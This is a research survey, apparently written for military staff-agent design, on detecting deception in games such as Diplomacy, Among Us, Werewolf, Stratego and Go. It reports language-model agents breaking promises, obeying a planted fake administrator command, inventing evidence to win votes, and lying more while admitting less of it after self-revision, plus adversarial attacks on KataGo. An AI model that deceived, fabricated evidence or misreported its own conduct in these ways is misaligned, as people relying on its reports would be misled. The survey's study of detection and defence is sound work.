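Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the 12 games, 80 of them lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which also received the board position and Cicero's predictions of the sender's moves. In the table, recall is the share of lies each detector flagged.

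| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama, asked whether the sender is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing promised and predicted moves | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama, given bait, switch and edge | 8.1% | 57.5% |
| Weighted sum of bait, switch and edge | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
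| CTRL-D, with moves translated by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |

CTRL-D caught about as many lies as people did but raised far fewer false alarms. The figures for people and for the earlier network probably come from Peskov and colleagues' own test messages, so the comparison is approximate. Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages when asked directly. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. It often treated a sender's failure to match Cicero's predicted move as proof of deceit, although a player usually has many reasonable moves. A stronger model might do much better, so the experiment is weak evidence of what current models could manage.

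The 95% precision is uncertain because it is based on only 20 messages that CTRL-D flagged, 19 of which were lies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Lies were also more common in the test than in the 12 games as a whole. If 5% of messages were lies and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 92%.

A second test used messages from a much larger collection of online games, in which both people and Cicero had played. Nobody had labelled the lies, so reviewers compared what each flagged sender had promised with the orders that sender then gave. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those flags were correct. Llama, comparing promised and predicted moves, flagged 6.6%, and 28.2% of those flags were correct. Per 1,000 messages, CTRL-D caught about 10 lies and raised about 4 false alarms, while Llama caught about 19 lies and raised about 47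 false alarms. CTRL-D is the better choice if each alarm interrupts somebody. If checking is easy and missing a lie does serious harm, the 9 extra lies Llama catches might justify its extra false alarms.

Wongkamjan and colleagues want the alarms to create "friction", prompting players to question an offer before acting on it. DARPA funded the research through a programme with the same aim. The researchers have not yet tried the detector in live games, so it is unknown whether players would heed the warnings or play better because of them.

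### What a liar could still get past it

Judging an offer by the sender's incentives has an advantage over the injection defences, which attackers could often beat by rewording. England can phrase its offer as a plea, a threat or a joke, and an attack on an empty Brest is still worth 0.27 to it. To lower that figure, England has to propose something it would gain less from. If a liar has to give up most of the gain to avoid suspicion, the defence has partly worked even when the lie succeeds.

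But CTRL-D uses a message's wording as well as the sender's incentives. The weighted sum of the three numbers did no better than human recipients, and CTRL-D reached high precision only when the network also took the wording as input. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not report how the same network does on wording alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the value function contributes. If the network relies heavily on phrases typical of these players, a liar could get past it by rewording the message. One could test this by rewriting each lie in ten ways, keeping the proposed moves the same, and counting how often the verdict changes.

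Rewording can also make the parser fail. CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. The parser found no proposed moves in 41 of these and got the moves wrong in the other 20. Correcting the parser's translations by hand let CTRL-D catch only five more lies, so better parsing would not be enough on its own.

Many lies don't propose a move. By a rough keyword count, only 286 of the 842 lies in the original games were about moves. Others were false excuses, professions of friendship or claims not to have decided yet. *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes a later detector trained on the same games, gives an example in which Italy falsely assures another player that everything it has said all game was true. That message may do more damage than a false offer, but it contains no move for the value function to evaluate.

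CTRL-D also misses lies that bring little immediate profit, because the edge is close to zero. A player might lie about a minor move to protect an ally, for example, or to see whether the recipient passes the story on. CTRL-D can also wrongly flag an honest player who would gain a lot by lying. In its one false alarm in the first test, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept its word, even though betraying Russia would have brought a short-term gain. The value function measured that gain correctly but left out Germany's reasons for forgoing it, which may have included its reputation.

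This method depends on a value function that is roughly right about what the sender wants. Cicero's value function is for Diplomacy, which has fixed rules, a known goal and more than 125,000 recorded human games to learn from. A player who wants revenge more than a win would be harder for Cicero to predict.

### When the other players are language models

Language models can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training, and they break promises far more often than you would expect from the human lie rate. Duffy and colleagues had each of four models play France in eight games. One judging model identified France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders.

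| Model | Promises not to attack | Promises to stay neutral | Promises to join an attack | Promises to support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The figures show the share of each kind of promise that the model broke. A recipient could learn a good deal from the kind of promise alone. Gemini kept about nine in ten of its promises to stay neutral but only about a third of its promises of support. A promise of support requires it to do something specific with a unit it may want elsewhere.

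These figures can't be read as lie rates, because general-purpose models in the same study gave illegal orders 6% to 14% of the time, and some may have forgotten what they had promised. The judging models also made errors, and agreed with one another on 84% of a sample of messages. A value function that assumes a competent, self-interested sender would explain accidental broken promises badly, because a confused ally can break a promise it would have profited from keeping. Accidental and deliberate broken promises do the recipient the same damage, which favours Cicero's approach of predicting what the sender will do over trying to identify lies.

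*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* comes closer to separating lies from changes of mind. This 2026 study had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, publicly announce a move in a simple game and then choose one privately. The models readily broke their promises out of self-interest. A judging model read the private reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and scored how much awareness of deceiving the others each player showed. The scale ran from not mentioning the announcement to considering that nobody could see the player deviate. An opponent in a real negotiation could not read that reasoning, but a developer could use it to label training examples, as Peskov and colleagues used players' own confessions.

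Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily language models fall for deception. They set up a position in which all six other powers, each played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to improve its standing. Lies worked 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved little. A planted command disguised as coming from an administrator worked 31% of the time. Mistral-Small is a small model and had no warning, so we can infer little about stronger agents from these rates. But the results show that an incentive test also needs a defence against injection, because a planted command can bypass the agent's judgement without making an offer for the test to assess.

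Agents could also practice cheaply in the same software. A small model can finish a game for about $1, and researchers can replay a single turn many times without playing out the rest. A trainer could therefore give an agent the same offer in the same position, sometimes from a sender that will honor it and sometimes from one that won't, and reward the agent based on how its moves turn out. The next section covers later work in which agents learn to find a liar from conversation.

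### Applying the test to an intelligence report

An intelligence report seldom contains a request, so a staff agent would first have to work out what the brigade would do if it believed the report. This approach suits military deception because the Army manual's measure of a deception is the action it causes. At the river, the informant's message that the bridging equipment is on the southern road amounts to a request to move the reserve south.

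The agent can then use the values from the river game. Suppose the reserve is in the north and a message puts the equipment on the southern road. If the message is true, moving the reserve south saves the brigade a loss of 1 (the bait). If the enemy is coming north, the brigade loses 3 by moving (the switch) and the enemy gains 3 (the edge). Now suppose the reserve is in the south and a message puts the equipment on the northern road. If the message is true, moving the reserve north saves the brigade a loss of 3. If it is false, the brigade loses only 1 by moving and the enemy gains only 1. A lie that draws the reserve south is worth three times as much to the enemy as one that draws it north, so the agent should ask for more evidence before acting on the southern message.

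The agent can use the calculation to see where a lie would benefit the sender, and so which of the day's hundreds of reports to check with a second drone flight or a phone call. The calculation does not show that the southern message is false, because a true message would get the same numbers, however it was worded.

In Diplomacy the recipient also knows who sent the offer and what that player is trying to win. The informant may be loyal, mistaken or working for the enemy, and the enemy's gain explains the message only in the last case. The agent therefore has to combine the edge with an estimate of who controls the source, as in the example of the engineer's account. It also needs to know the enemy's aims. If the enemy does not intend to cross and only wants the brigade to wear out its vehicles by moving back and forth, the river table gives that plan a value of zero, and the agent will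 accept the reports that serve it.

An agent that discarded every report with a high score would make a different mistake by rejecting some true ones. The German attack plans that Belgium obtained in early 1940 were real, but they would have scored very high on bait because knowing where an attack will fall is very valuable to the defender.

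## Among Us and similar games: learning to find a lying player

Social deduction games split the players into a large honest team and a small hidden one, unlike Diplomacy, where any player may lie to any other. The hidden players know who is on which side and pretend to belong to the majority. The majority has to identify them by talking and then vote them out. The hidden players kill villagers at night in Werewolf, also called Mafia, and sabotage missions in Avalon. A headquarters would face a similar problem if the enemy took control of one of its agents and the others had to work out which one.

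These games suit training because the software assigns the roles, so it can score a guess about a player's role immediately, in as many games as the trainer can run. In the Diplomacy research, players had to label their own lies.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) trained language models to play a simplified text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins by killing all but one of them. Players can see who is in their room and who is leaving it, but a crewmate sees nothing while working on a task. When someone reports a body, the living players each send two short messages and then vote. Unlike players of Mafia, players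 of Among Us can support an accusation with something they saw.

A reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives little information about whether any particular message helped. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others were right. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals.

The first teaches listening. Before the discussion and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives each player. Training then minimises

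$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau)$$

where *q* is the true impostor, *τ* is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and *π* is the probability it gives to *q*. The loss is about 1.4 if the crewmate gives the impostor a probability of 25%, and about 0.1 at 90%.

The second signal teaches speaking. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor after a message, and $B_{t'}$ the sum before it. The speaker's reward is

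$$r_{\text{speak}}=B_t-B_{t'}$$

Suppose Green is the impostor, and three crewmates put the probability of that at 20%, 30% and 40%. One of them says it saw Green leaving the room where the body was, and the probabilities rise to 50%, 60% and 70%. Their sum increases from 0.9 to 1.8, so the speaker earns a reward of 0.9. An accusation that drew suspicion away from Green would earn a negative reward. The impostor's reward has the opposite sign, so it learns to say things that make the crewmates suspect it less.

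### What the crewmates learned

Training on the listening signal alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 62%. A model nearly five times as large reached only 65% with the same training.

Sarkar and colleagues then measured how often crews won in a standard four-room game against an impostor that was not learning. Untrained models won less than 20% of the time. Crewmates trained only on the game's rewards did much better, and the full method doubled their win rate. Most of that improvement came from the listening signal, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening signal, even crewmates that could identify the impostor at the start lost that skill and ended up voting for everyone with equal probability.

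A fixed impostor is easy to beat, so the researchers next trained impostors against the crew and the crew against those impostors, over several rounds. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and accuse someone else, and crewmates who had not witnessed the killing sometimes supported them. The crew can also win by finishing its tasks, so its win rate does not measure how often it found the impostor.

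When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes developed a convention of staying silent so they could vote out the impostor, the only player who spoke. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but an impostor that knew about them could copy the crew. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by freezing one crewmate so that it could not learn a new convention. Staff agents in a headquarters that train only with one another might likewise come to trust a private habit that an enemy could imitate.

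The crewmates also invented evidence. The speaking reward depends on whether a message moves the others towards the right answer, and a made-up sighting can do that as well as a real one. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game. A staff agent with the same habit might correctly suspect the informant at the river and then make up a drone sighting to convince the commander. The game software records where every player has been, so a trainer could check each claim against those records and penalise false ones.

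A third problem is that every game has exactly one impostor, and the listening signal always rewards naming someone. In a headquarters where on most days no agent is compromised, a player that kept naming someone would regularly accuse an honest agent. Adding games with no impostor should help.

### Rewarding correct guesses works better than rewarding wins

A later study supports rewarding models for more than winning. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained models on six games with a reward only for winning. Progress was erratic, and in Werewolf the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but finished at about 0.38.

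Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked much better. One model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's side rose from about 55% to 78%. The training also taught it to use new evidence. Before training, its guesses in Werewolf were slightly worse on the third day than on the first, although it had more discussion to use. After training, they were much better on the third day than on the first.

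Training on wins alone did work for one Avalon role, the Assassin. If the Assassin's side loses the missions, it can still win by identifying Merlin, a player on the other side. Much of the Assassin's success depends on this single guess, so a win is strong evidence that the guess was good.

The same approach can also train a player to lie. In a shorter version of Werewolf, a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to get somebody else voted out. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues rewarded the Minion when the others voted for an innocent player of its choice. All five models they tried got better at this, but by very different amounts.

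They also trained a model to play every villager in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for both reading the other players and influencing them. Its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine different models playing the werewolves, it won between 72% and 96% of games.

These win rates probably overstate how well the trained model detects lies. The werewolves in that test were not learning, and the model controlled every villager. Having one model control a whole team is also what let Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates win through private conventions. The model's guesses about who was a werewolf scored only 0.52 to 0.64 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a player names every werewolf and accuses nobody else.

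Persuasion can make a team perform worse if its members have poor judgement. In a test without any training, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games as the villagers. When it was prompted to plan how to influence the others, it won 12%. When it was also prompted to work out who was lying, it won 34%. A staff agent should therefore learn to judge reports before it learns to argue for its conclusions.

### When only the liars learn

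Competition can also push agents towards lying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each scenario has a client's request and two bidders, whose real skills, costs and timetables are private. GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner based on what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can see the private facts, counts the deceptive claims.

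After a session, the bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions, but its parameters do not change. The table averages the results for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
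| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

All four measures rose, but the bidders were already lying in most sessions. They won about six times as many contracts while making only about 10% more deceptive claims, so much of their success may have come from better sales pitches or more convincing lies. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that alternatives cannot displace, but their experiment is limited evidence for this because each agent revised its instructions only once.

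In other runs, the researchers steered the revision towards honesty or deception. Gemini won every contract after the honest version, so a bidder steered towards honesty could still win. Yet Gemini and Kimi-K2 then made more deceptive claims per session than after unguided revision, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this as showing that honest bidders need more rhetoric. But the measure is supposed to count deceptive claims, so either the guidance failed or the auditor was counting ordinary salesmanship as deceit.

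Revision towards deception also made the agents less likely to admit that they had deceived. They admitted all the deception that the auditor had found after unguided revision, but after revision towards deception, Gemini admitted 67% of it and Qwen 70%. A trainer who relied on such agents to label their own lies, as the Diplomacy players did, would miss about a third of the lies.

Whether repeated games produce better liars or better detectors depends largely on which players learn and what they are rewarded for. Ying and colleagues' bidders learned from winning and losing, while the client stayed the same and never found out whether the winner could do the work. In Among Us, both sides learned and neither dominated. The bidding contest would be fairer if the client found out how each contract turned out and could revise its instructions too.

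The same problem could arise in the Relational Staff described in the CSIS report, where clusters of agents draft rival plans and a human switcher chooses one, much as the client chooses among the bidders. If the clusters are rewarded when the switcher picks their plan, they have a reason to exaggerate its chances and hide its weaknesses. Rewarding them instead for how the plan performs in the exercise, and penalising false claims about it, would reduce that incentive.

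### Most of the deception may be vague

A defender also needs practice with the kinds of deception it will meet. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 and had another model, Gemini, classify what the players said. Of the statements Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive. For example, an impostor might say that it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Another 2.2% were false, 0.7% left out relevant facts, and Gemini could not classify the rest.

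Vagueness did not help the impostors win. It was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But longer games have more ejections and more talk of every kind, so the link may partly reflect game length. Talking more did not help the crewmates either, but they won more often when their discussions led to ejections.

The 91.2% figure may overstate how much of this was strategy. Crewmates, who have little reason to deceive, also made vague statements more often than any other kind, so the model may simply talk that way. Llama 3.2 is also an old model, and the newer models that played bidders in Ying and colleagues' study told plenty of outright lies. An impostor's lie is also easier to catch than a bidder's, because another player may have seen where the impostor really was, whereas the client has no way to check a bidder's claims.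 An enemy will probably also lie more boldly where nobody can check, so a staff agent needs practice with both vague statements and outright lies.

Collections of training examples can easily leave out vague deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of Among Us statements for testing probes, which are classifiers meant to detect lying from a model's internal activity. It labels each statement both for whether the speaker is an impostor and for whether the statement is false. This is a good design, because a probe that had only learned to recognise impostors could otherwise seem to recognise lies. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers created 1,616 examples by telling a model in the crewmate's position to assert a particular falsehood. However, they excluded statements that were misleading but not false, so a probe could do well on this set and still miss most of the deception that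 Milkowski and Weninger found.

### Scoring a lie detector by the games it wins

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system has lied. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a facility is secure, and its instructions suggest covering up a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, but wrote its answer like a scene in a novel, describing its posture and facial expression. The answer counts as dishonest in this test, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

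One proposed way to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies is to have two equally good players compete in a game where lying sometimes helps a player win. Each should win about half the time. If one player then gets the detector and it works, that player should win more often.

Smith and colleagues point out two problems. First, the detector may learn a shortcut specific to the game. In Werewolf, for example, werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising werewolves. Testing it on variations of the game and on related games would help expose this. Second, current models may struggle to lie without writing out private reasoning first. If the other player can read that reasoning, it will probably spot the lies without a detector. A detector that examines a model's internal activity therefore has to do better than reading the model's reasoning.

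The method also needs many games. If a detector raises the win rate from 50% to 60%, about 200 games would usually be enough to show the improvement, but a rise to 55% would take about 800. Small language models can play that many fairly cheaply, but a military exercise with human officers could not be repeated so often.

The win rate has the advantage of reflecting the harm done by false alarms, since a crew that ejects an honest member loses a worker and a vote. But the result applies only to games with a similar amount of lying. A detector that helps when one player in five is an impostor could do harm in a headquarters where almost everyone is honest. Researchers could test CTRL-D, the Diplomacy detector, the same way, by giving it to some players in live games and not to others.

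Whether the sender meant to deceive matters less to a staff agent, as it does to a Diplomacy player. An army could use a probe on its own agents but not on the enemy. But a probe would not have flagged the logistics agent at the river, because that agent believed its own argument.

### A checker that learns from a misleading solver

In an earlier experiment without conversation, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model to check solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward when the checker accepted a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the "sneaky" role. The checker learned from both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and then the solver trained against the improved checker.

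Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also found the helpful solutions easier to check. But they got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the training also made the misleading model better at deceiving people. As with GPT-Red, a developer would have to keep that model away from anyone who might misuse it.

The checker had an easier job than a crewmate in Among Us, who has to combine what they saw with what others say they saw. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to find the answer, so a careful reader can find the false step. The fuel argument at the river is even harder to check, because the text never mentions the missing depot. Practice against a sneaky solver might teach a staff agent to find a bad inference, but the agent would also need to ask what an argument left out and look for it elsewhere.

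### Whether the skill carries over to other settings

All these results come from games or artificial tasks, and the agents were tested only in conditions close to their training. Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates that coped with different numbers of players and tasks. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained villagers that beat unfamiliar opponents, but at the same game. They caution that agents that succeed against language models may not succeed against people, who may interpret confidence and deception differently.

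Ying and colleagues tested whether instructions that an agent had written after one contract would work in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with the deceptive instructions. With the honest ones, Qwen won about six. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better than honesty, which is plausible, since "claim whatever the client wants" applies to any contract while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do. But a difference of about three contracts is weak evidence, and all nine scenarios were bidding contests with the same kind of client.

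Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue more broadly in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that methods for building trust and manipulating beliefs in games would also work for fraud and disinformation, because the mechanisms are similar. They do not test this. They propose that researchers who build the riskier kinds of deceptive system should have to develop ways to detect and counter them at the same time. That is sensible even if the methods transfer poorly from games, since a detector has to be trained against a deceptive system anyway.

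Some of what the games teach a defender should be useful elsewhere. A crewmate learns to compare accounts of who was where and to revise its suspicions as evidence comes in. An agent on a brigade's staff needs to do the same with reports of enemy columns. Other lessons could be harmful, such as learning to assume that somebody is always lying. A player also knows every possible suspect, while a false military report might come from a source the brigade has never heard of.

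An army could test this by training one copy of a model on social deduction games and giving another copy the same amount of ordinary training. Both would then read the same intelligence files, some with planted lies, some with honest mistakes and many with neither. The army should compare how many lies each copy catches, how many true reports it rejects and whether it recommends the right crossing. If the game-trained copy did no better, the army should spend its effort on exercises that are more like staff work.

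## Stratego and Go: what self-play protects against and what it misses

The language models that played Among Us and Werewolf had little practice compared with board-game programs, some of which play hundreds of millions of games against themselves. Results in Stratego and Go show how far this self-play can protect an agent. Stratego players hide the ranks of their pieces and bluff constantly, and a program trained by self-play has beaten the best human player by a wide margin. In Go, where both players see the whole board, a program stronger than any professional can still lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

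### Limiting losses to bluffs

Suppose two players contest a hill worth 2. The attacker's force is strong half the time, and only the attacker knows when. The attacker can give up the hill or stake 1 by advancing. If the attacker advances, the defender can give up the hill or stake 1 and fight. The attacker wins the fight only if its force is strong, and the winner takes the hill and the loser's stake.

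A strong attacker always advances. If weak attackers never advanced, the defender would withdraw every time, so bluffing would start to work. But if weak attackers always advanced, bluffing would lose because the defender would always fight. At equilibrium, the attacker bluffs just often enough that the defender does equally well by fighting or withdrawing.

Let *b* be the share of weak positions in which the attacker bluffs. Strong and weak positions are equally common, so there are *b* bluffs for every genuine advance. Fighting a bluff gains the defender 3 (the hill and the attacker's stake), fighting a strong attacker loses 1, and withdrawing gains nothing. The defender is indifferent when

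$$3b-1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\tfrac13$$

Now let *c* be the share of advances that the defender fights. A bluff gains 2 if the defender withdraws and loses 1 if the defender fights, while giving up the hill gains nothing. A weak attacker is indifferent when

$$2(1-c)-c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\tfrac23$$

The table shows how much the attacker can gain per round against different defenders.

| Defender | Attacker's best reply | Attacker's average gain |
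|---|---|---|
| Always withdraws | Always bluff | 2.00 |
| Always fights | Never bluff | 1.50 |
| Fights two advances in three | Any amount of bluffing | 1.33 |
| Can tell which advances are bluffs | Never bluff | 1.00 |

A defender can fight two advances in three without judging whether any particular one is a bluff. At equilibrium, one advance in four is a bluff, yet this defender holds the attacker to 1.33, compared with 2.00 for a defender that believes every advance. Perfect lie detection would reduce the attacker's 1.33 by only another 0.33, so in this game a player that can't detect bluffs at all still gets two-thirds of the benefit of perfect detection.

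The defender does need to know what the hill and the stakes are worth. And the 1.33 is an average over many rounds, so a brigade that defends a river only once could still lose everything if it guesses wrong.

### DeepNash learns to bluff

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. The player who captures the other's flag wins. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can calculate the right amount of bluffing with the method used above. Simple self-play can also cycle through strategies without settling on one, as it did in the river game.

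Google DeepMind (2022) announced DeepNash, a program designed to settle near a Nash equilibrium. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes its training as a cycle of three steps. The program first changes the game by adding a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy, which damps the circling. It then learns a solution to the changed game, and that solution becomes the next reference strategy.

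DeepNash learned to move weak pieces as though they were strong, and strong ones as though they were weak. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against people on Gravon, a Stratego website, where it ranked third. Google DeepMind described its play as very hard to exploit.

A high ranking is weak evidence for that. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had an interest in finding fault, but DeepNash's results at the 2023 Stratego World Championship support them. It won 19 demonstration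 games there and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

### Ataraxos beats the best human player

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learned only from self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps the program's play close to random, and each update can change its strategy a lot. The penalty and the size of the updates then shrink together. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

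A third network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. During self-play the software has access to these identities, so the network can learn from the right answers. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos generates many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves in each one, and shifts its strategy slightly towards the moves that turned out best.

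These guesses help less than one might expect. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, Ataraxos scored 2218 with them and 2148 when it instead guessed as if the opponent arranged and moved pieces at random. A 70-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of games. With no look-ahead, the program scored 2095. The network that chooses moves may make its own guesses, so these figures don't isolate how much reading an opponent helps. They are consistent with the lesson of the hill example, that a player can do well against bluffs without identifying them.

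Another test shows a danger of self-play. A penalty normally keeps the look-ahead close to the strategy learned in training. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1733 because the look-ahead had adapted to quirks in the program's own play that other opponents did not share.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

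The margins were smaller in Barrage, a version with 8 pieces a side and more bluffing. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against top players, but without look-ahead it beat Niemeijer only 26 to 21, with 3 draws. With look-ahead, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

Training Ataraxos for Stratego cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. An army could easily afford such a program, but it would lack the fast and accurate simulator of its own problem that the method depends on.

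Simple self-play has also worked in other games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Another program, Solly, learned by self-play to play a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bidding game built on bluffing. Dewey, Botyánszki and Moallemi (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, report that Solly played at an elite human level and beat leading language models. Those models played better and used less text when the researchers gave them Solly's strategy to guide them. A staff agent might likewise consult a small specialist program on a narrow question, such as how often to guard each crossing.

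### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacker programs solely to beat it. The attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but could not see its parameters.

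A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

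So they trained another attacker against the version with the rule. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

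The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in July 2026. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he won that match 2–1 but still doubted he could win consistently on those terms. Before the match, Shin said that people simply cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). These results are compatible because the expert exploited a blind spot, while Shin tried to play better Go than KataGo.

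KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count the empty points next to it. The network may have learned to count them by passing information from stone to stone. This shortcut would work more than 99.9% of the time but could fail when the stones form a ring. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

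### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

An expert can explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring attack, so the weakness it exploits looks easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, it went from winning no games to as many as 92%. Another attacker used a trick that did not involve a ring, inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

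For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. When KataGo's results stopped improving, the attacker trained against the new version. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

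As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and they suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. The new program learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players.

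The table shows how often new attackers beat each defence.

| Defence | New attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
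| Nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

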